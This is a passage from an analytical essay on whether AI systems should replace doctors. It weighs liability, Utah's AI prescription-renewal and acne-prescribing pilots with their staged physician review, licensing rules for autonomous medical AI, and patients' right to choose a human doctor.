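They also exclude surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures that robots can't yet perform alone. They acknowledge studies in which doctors matched or beat AI, including on cases with unusual features, and tests in which language models behaved unpredictably when testers tried to make them fail. Seampoint's *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine* cites an experiment by Arya Rao and colleagues, who tested 21 models at each step of a diagnosis and found their reasoning brittle where the case was most uncertain.

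The five tasks differ in how success is measured. A later scan or blood test can show that a diagnosis was wrong, but "guideline-concordant treatment" measures whether a prescription matches a guideline. By that measure, the pianist's decision to decline chemotherapy would count as a failure. In Zeltzer's study, neither recommendation was inadequate in 88 of the 199 disagreements. When both options are acceptable, a lower error rate is no reason to prefer the machine's recommendation, and the choice should probably depend on what the patient wants.

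### The doorman

Wachter's title refers to a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door. The hotel saves a salary, then discovers that the doorman also called taxis, recognised guests and kept out thieves. Wachter thinks that doctors also do much besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and that patients will still value this other work. In his book *A Giant Leap*, he predicts that the best care will come from doctors who use AI, while care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

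Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors' errors can. Doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year in the United States, and between 15% and 35% of older people living at home take drugs that specialists consider unsuitable for them. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes a doctor's presence carries no risk. But nobody has measured whether the harm from doctors' errors outweighs the value of the other things they do.

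Many patients would presumably let a language model treat them in an emergency room if it made half as many fatal mistakes as doctors do. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* quotes John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, who doubts that anyone with chest pain wants a language model to treat them there. He may be right about what people want today.

Prasad accepts that AI may make many decisions better than most doctors and that doctors who override it may do harm. He thinks patients will always need human comfort, but doubts it has to come from an oncologist, who may spend about 5% of the week on long end-of-life talks. A nurse chosen for kindness might provide it better and visit the patient at home. John Lantos, a physician and ethicist who recently had serious heart treatment, goes further. His doctors were excellent at the procedures, but he found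 chatbots better at helping him understand what was going on.

Lantos and Prasad weaken the argument that only the doctor who decides can supply the human part of medicine, though one patient's experience can't settle what others want. Neither offers a substitute for a person who can be asked why she chose this treatment for this patient, which is what Parsons and Rodman care about.

### Liability when nobody can override

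When AI fully displaces the doctor, no doctor is left to override it, so the argument for liability pressure no longer depends on whether doctors choose their overrides badly or whether fear of a lawsuit improves the choice. The remaining questions are how often the system harms people and whether the company or hospital running it has a reason to reduce that number.

One advantage of suing a company rather than a professional is that the company can correct its software for every patient at once. Removing the professional also addresses a concern about fairness. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls Stanford law professor Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to sue a doctor who trusted an AI after it had been right 20 times in a row.

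The company would still pay only for injuries that lead to successful claims. If patients sue over missed diseases but never over needless tests, the company has the same incentive as a doctor who fears lawsuits to order too many tests, and it can do so in every case at once. If its terms of service make suing difficult, it has too little reason to prevent either mistake.

Suppose, hypothetically, that one automated prescription in 100,000 causes an injury worth $1 million, an average of $10 of harm per prescription. A company charging $4 per prescription and paying full damages would have to raise its price or make the system safer. If damages were capped at $10,000 per injury, it would owe an average of ten cents per prescription and could leave both its price and its system unchanged.

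### Utah's prescribing pilots

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to pay an AI service called Doctronic $4 to renew a prescription for any of about 190 medicines. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene.

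Utah's plan removes human review in stages. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 after it goes out. From then on, the system operates without routine review and involves a clinician only when its own rules require it.

The results so far are limited. Doctronic received 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The company says its system agreed with doctors 97% of the time and that no patient was harmed. Even with no harm in 600 renewals, the true rate of harm could be as high as one in 200. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and saw a safety concern. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to examine the results.

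Agreement with doctors is also an odd test for a system that is supposed to be better than they are. A system would score below 100% whether it caught doctors' mistakes or made new ones. Utah would have to track patients' outcomes to tell the difference.

Renewing a prescription can also involve checking whether the drug is still safe and suitable for the patient. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, says he often finds that people's health or circumstances have changed when he sees them after six months. Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, requires blood tests to be used safely. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to test results. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the board wanted the pilot halted.

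An injured patient might find it hard to get compensation. The same researchers report that Doctronic's terms deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require each patient to go to private arbitration instead of court. Utah's agreement also frees the company from the usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient, and that record could be the patient's best evidence. However, the company carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' legal remedies.

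In October Utah approved a second kind of pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) calls it the first state-regulated path for initial prescriptions by AI. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), from Becker's Hospital Review, the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

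Acne creams are a sensible place to start, since a bad choice will rarely do lasting damage. The permanent weekly sample is useful too, but it needs to be large. Suppose a physician checks 50 prescriptions a week and a software update raises the share of bad ones from 1% to 3%. In one week she would expect to find one or two instead of none or one, and might not suspect a problem. After eight weeks she would have found about 12 instead of four, but by then many more patients would have received a bad prescription.

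Utah has since added other companies and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The state's two big health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

### Keeping a doctor in by law

To protect doctors' skills and the supply of fresh training data, Froomkin and colleagues want the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a physician. They considered other remedies, including a control group of patients, rival teams, a tax on AI to support a corps of expert radiologists, and an exemption from malpractice law.

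A doctor's involvement is "meaningful" only if she can overrule the system. Otherwise, she is only signing the form. But if she can overrule a better system, some patients will suffer from her mistakes, and Froomkin and colleagues accept that her contribution may lower the chance of a good result. Their rule may therefore mean worse care for current patients, without their consent, in order to keep future systems reliable.

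A hospital could get much of the benefit without having doctors diagnose every patient. Doctors might diagnose one patient in 20, chosen at random, without seeing the system's answer. The hospital would follow the system by default, send serious disagreements to a second doctor, and record how each case turned out. That would keep some doctors in practice, produce data independent of the system, and reveal any fall in its accuracy. The other 19 patients would be less protected if one of them had an unusual feature that only a person would notice, so patients and nurses would also need a way to stop the system and call a doctor.

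### Lawsuits or licences

Negligence law is a poor way to remove the professional from the decision. A hospital that feared lawsuits over wrongly overriding the AI would probably keep its doctors, because regulation and payment still assume that someone supervises. The doctors would learn never to disagree with the AI. It would then in effect make the decisions, while patients still paid for a doctor and believed that she had decided. Nobody would have tested whether the system was safe without supervision.

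A regulator can require that test before granting a licence. It could assign patients at random to AI alone or to a doctor using AI, and count the injuries. If 2% of patients suffered a harmful error with a doctor and 1.5% with AI alone, the trial would need nearly 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would be more than nine times the number of people who made requests to Doctronic in nine months, but only about a fifth of the number in the Swedish breast screening trial. The regulator could then limit the licence to the kinds of patient in the trial.

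How well licensing works depends on its conditions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model law from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, that would let states license companies to diagnose and prescribe through fully autonomous AI. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. A company would first get a two-year provisional licence. If the state did not decide within 90 days, this licence would issue automatically on the company's sworn statement. The company would get a full licence once its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".

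Under the automatic licence, patients could be exposed to a system that a slow or understaffed agency had never examined. The performance standard is also too low. Suppose that in 1,000 cases doctors alone make 60 harmful errors, doctors with AI make 45 and a system alone makes 55. The system would qualify for a full licence, although patients would do better with a doctor who used it. The model law does, however, recognise a provider–patient relationship when a patient relies on the AI, whereas Doctronic's terms deny that such a relationship exists.

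The Food and Drug Administration has raised the related idea of assessing generative AI devices much as medicine assesses physicians. Exams and supervised practice would suit a system that handles many different problems. But a licensed system could harm far more patients than a single doctor could, because it may treat people across a whole state, so the regulator would need to keep testing it after each update.

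Lawsuits would still be necessary under licensing. A company whose AI had passed its trial could still ignore complaints or release a careless update, and the patients it injured would need compensation. A regulator could require insurance, proper records and access to the courts as conditions of the licence.

### A right to choose a human

Even if AI alone is safer on average, an adult patient should usually be able to ask for a human doctor, because she takes most of the risk herself. This argument is weaker when a parent chooses for a child, or when a missed infection could spread. European Union data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

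Emanuel and his co-authors could fairly object that patients may choose badly. In the earlier example, radiologists misread 60 of 1,000 scans and the system misread 40, so a patient who insists on the radiologist raises her risk of an error from 4% to 6%. Some people would accept the extra risk to have a doctor who knows them, but others would not, so patients should hear both figures before they decide. Someone with no doctor nearby should be able to choose the machine's $4 renewal, because she may otherwise run out of medicine.

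The right to choose a doctor would mean little if the machine cost $4 and the doctor cost $200 with a three-month wait. Insurers and governments would have to decide how much of the difference to cover, and they could reasonably pay more for a conversation about chemotherapy than for a repeat prescription of acne cream. The law would also have to protect the doctor. If a patient chooses her after seeing both error rates, and she makes a mistake that a competent doctor could make, a court should not find her negligent just because the machine would have got it right.
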